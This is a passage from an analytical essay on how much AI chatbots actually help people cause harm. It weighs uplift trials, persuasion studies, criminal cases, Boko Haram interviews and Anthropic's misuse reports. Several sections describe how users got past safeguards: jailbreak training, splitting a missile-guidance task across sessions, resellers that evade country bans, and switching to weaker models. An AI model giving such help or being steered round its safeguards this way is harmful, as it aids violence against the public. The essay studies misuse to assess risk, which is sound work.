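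### Plans improve more than laboratory work

UK AISI seems to have found the opposite. In its internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they could use a model, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed.

The two findings don't conflict. "Can succeed" is a statement about p₁, and it was also true in Massachusetts, where four novices completed the core tasks with models, though five did so without them. UK AISI gives no success rates or comparison group for its laboratory work, so uplift can't be calculated from its statement. Motivation may also explain the link between use and success, since keen participants probably ask more questions and work harder. In Massachusetts, heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells.

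The difference between the two sets of results may still be real. UK AISI tested an unspecified mix of models and tasks, and its participants may have had easier tasks or better training in how to prompt the models.

UK AISI reports that non-experts who used models to write a laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as a group using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. For example, if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.25. The model group's odds would then be 1.175, which is a success rate of 54 per cent.

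Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a gain of similar size on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Their 57 novices, some with up to 13 hours for a problem, were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of four tests, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. But the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this is weak evidence of who would do better given the same time. The models often did better alone than with a novice operating them, so the result partly measures the models' own exam performance.

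A model can greatly improve people's written plans but have little visible effect on their laboratory results. Suppose it doubles the share of novices who have a workable plan, from 30 to 60 per cent, but only one in ten people with a plan has the manual skill to carry it out. Complete successes would then rise from 3 to 6 per cent. In groups the size of those in Massachusetts, about two people would succeed without the model and about five with it, a difference that chance could easily hide or reverse. This seems the most likely explanation of the whole pattern, though nobody has given the same people both the written and practical tests.

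Zhang and colleagues also asked participants whether safeguards had hindered them, and 89.6 per cent reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to both beneficial and harmful work. The figure is self-reported, and some participants had experience of testing models, but it suggests that much of the useful material in this subject did not require a jailbreak.

### Persuasion, where errors may not matter

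False propaganda can work as well as true propaganda, so an experiment on it needs a measure other than accuracy. For *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write articles making the same points as six articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns. They then surveyed 8,221 Americans. Of those who had read nothing on the subject, 24.4 per cent agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the original articles and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's.

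The uplift depends on the comparison. GPT-3's text raised agreement by 19 points compared with showing readers no article. It was slightly less persuasive than the propagandists' own writing, though the gap closed under some conditions when a person edited the instructions or picked the best output. A campaign with competent writers would get more text at lower cost, and one without them could benefit much more.

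Conversation with a chatbot may persuade people more effectively than a fixed article. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. The changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, whereas a similar loss of accuracy in technical instructions might make a project fail.

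Both experiments measured what people said they believed. Neither tested calls to violence, and it is hard to see how anyone could ethically test whether such a text leads a sympathetic reader to act. The experiments are good evidence that models can write persuasive political text, but we can only infer from them that models can write text that incites violence.

Persuasive text also has to reach people to have an effect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude. Anthropic traced one of them to a French advertising agency. That operation published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 invented news sites, but most of the articles drew little visible response. The operations that reached real audiences did so mainly through state media. For example, a Russian operator in the Central African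 Republic broadcast Claude's scripts daily on a local radio station.

Some of the silence may be because Anthropic shut down several operations early and can't follow content closely once it leaves Claude. Even so, distribution seems to have been a bigger obstacle than writing. Operators needed little ingenuity to get the text. They mostly gave ordinary editorial instructions and concealed who they were working for. When the Russian operator asked Claude to name real people as militants, Claude refused, and the operator settled for anonymous sources.

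### Attacks in the United States and Canada

Criminal cases, unlike experiments, involve people who really meant to do harm, but they are harder to interpret. In January 2025, Las Vegas police reported that the soldier who had blown up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel on New Year's Day had used ChatGPT while planning. The questions police released were plain and showed no sign of a jailbreak. OpenAI said the answers contained publicly available information and came with warnings. The soldier had served in the US Army's special forces, so he may well not have needed a chatbot to find out what he asked.

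Florida opened an investigation of OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Pearl (2026) cites that case in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* and observes that most of the sinister help chatbots have allegedly given consists of "general advice and encouragement". If the allegation is right, testing whether instructions work would not measure the harm. Encouragement affects the decision to attack, and a model can give it over a long conversation without answering any single question that a filter would flag as dangerous.

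After the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the shooter's account over violent content about eight months before the attack. It had not told the police because it saw no sign of an imminent plan. The ban doesn't show that ChatGPT helped with the attack or that anyone had jailbroken it.

### Questions about poisons and biological weapons

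In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. According to Pearl's summary, OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. The company banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It says it notifies them when it judges a danger to be real and credible.

Unnamed people familiar with the matter told the Journal that experts had reviewed the exchanges and judged some accurate enough to be deadly. Employees thought a high school biology student could follow some of the guides, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. The article adds that OpenAI had rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because too many refusals would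 block health researchers.

Neither account makes clear whether the users had jailbroken the model. If they got the answers just by asking, better resistance to jailbreaks would have made no difference. It is also unknown whether anyone tried to use the answers, or whether a novice could have followed them successfully. In the Massachusetts trial, most novices couldn't complete even the harmless version of such work.

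### Boko Haram

The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes one of the first detailed accounts of an armed group using chatbots. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, including mid-level commanders and technical specialists. The interviewees described chatbots as a general problem-solver for planning attacks, maintaining weapons, improving explosive devices and producing propaganda.

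The Islamic State has reportedly offered training in jailbreaks since 2023 and taught Boko Haram commanders to get past refusals, according to The Decoder. Chow (2026) adds in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* that foreign trainers brought laptops with software to hide users' locations and encrypt their traffic. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as saying that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards".

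The best-known example needed no jailbreak. Fighters asked a chatbot how to get motorcycles over the defensive trenches around military bases, practised, and reportedly used the technique in a successful attack. A stunt rider might ask the same question, and Pearl points out that a good book on motocross would probably have served as well. Juelich accepts that such a request isn't necessarily sinister. But in an AFP interview carried in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, she said safeguards should have stopped the requests about explosives. Former members credit chatbots with making their devices more powerful. The published summaries don't establish which of those answers took a jailbreak.

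The dates matter for judging present safeguards. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews mainly to 2023 and 2024, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. The earlier years are most likely those of the events described, since eNCA gives 2023 to 2024 as the period of use, with one account reaching into 2025. Most of the chatbots in these stories therefore predate the filters and training that made some systems much harder to jailbreak.

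This evidence comes from the memories of people who had left the group. They may exaggerate, and a fighter who believes a chatbot improved a device has no equivalent device built without a chatbot for comparison. Still, accounts from 27 people, several of whom had technical roles, are better evidence than the speculation that CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* finds behind many claims on the subject. Other groups show a similar interest. DW reports that two researchers at the organisation Moonshot saw extremists on messaging channels exchanging prompts, sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions and working out together how to get the answers they wanted. Tests that use one person and one account can therefore underestimate what a group can do, because it needs only one member who can find a jailbreak.

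### What Anthropic found on its own service

A company can read the conversations, so its records don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic published five biological cases and six involving conventional weapons from December 2025 to August 2026. It chose the cases it considered most notable and novel, and withheld the names of institutions and most technical details. The table covers the biological cases and the conventional weapons case that came closest to a working device.

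| Work | What the safeguards did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Research on making a virus more transmissible | Blocked the grant application; the users' platform later sent such requests to other companies' models | Editing of later research documents, and code for the platform |
| Research on bird flu in mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models | Mostly clerical help from two weak models |
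| Grant application on how certain viruses evade immunity | Did not block it | A complete draft in about an hour |
| Two projects on venoms and toxins | Left them largely alone, by design | Computational design work and progress reports |
| Guided rockets and missiles in Yemen | Blocked many requests but not all | Guidance software; a test launch apparently failed |

Only the Yemen case clearly involved jailbreaks in the usual sense. The users hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed its whole purpose. The biologists mostly used resellers and disguised connections to get around Anthropic's ban on customers in certain countries. When a filter stopped them, some switched to a weaker or more permissive model instead of looking for a better prompt. The filter was little obstacle to the toxin projects because Anthropic had aimed it at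 known weapons, and the researchers were working on new compounds with possible medical uses.

Anthropic does not claim that the biologists intended harm. A sweep of one month's activity linked to hostile state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company concludes that the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

Anthropic's estimates of uplift come from investigators reading transcripts, with no comparison group. The estimates are plausible for the clerical work, but Anthropic has an interest in finding that its filters pushed a researcher onto models too weak to help much. The weapons engineers already had expertise and hardware, and used Claude in place of additional programmers. An expert can spot a wrong answer that would cause a novice to fail, so the Massachusetts trial may understate what experts gain. Nobody has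 published a randomised trial of specialists doing this sort of work.

### Why case records can't supply the missing numbers

A rate needs a numerator and a denominator, and the records contain neither. The number of published cases is

published cases = actual cases × share detected × share published

If Anthropic detects half of all biological and weapons cases and publishes a tenth of those it detects, its 11 published cases would imply 220 actual ones. If it detects only 1 per cent and still publishes a tenth, they would imply 11,000. Neither estimate includes conversations with an open-weight model on a private computer. The Journal's "hundreds" are also hard to interpret. They are a tiny fraction of the several hundred million people who used ChatGPT each week in 2025, but they exclude users OpenAI didn't detect and may include students or crime writers.

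An attacker's use of a chatbot doesn't show that it made a difference. If 60 per cent of adults use chatbots, about six in ten attackers would be expected to have used one even if chatbots had no effect on violence. A more useful comparison would be with similar people who wanted to attack but had no chatbot, and police files don't contain such a group.

The missing cases could bias the estimate in either direction. Someone who gives up after a refusal leaves no crime to investigate, and neither does someone whose plan fails because the chatbot was wrong. An attacker who got crucial help from a model and deleted the conversation may look like one who worked alone. In the Las Vegas bombing, police had the questions the man asked the chatbot, but they could not determine whether he would have needed longer with a search engine, or how much longer.
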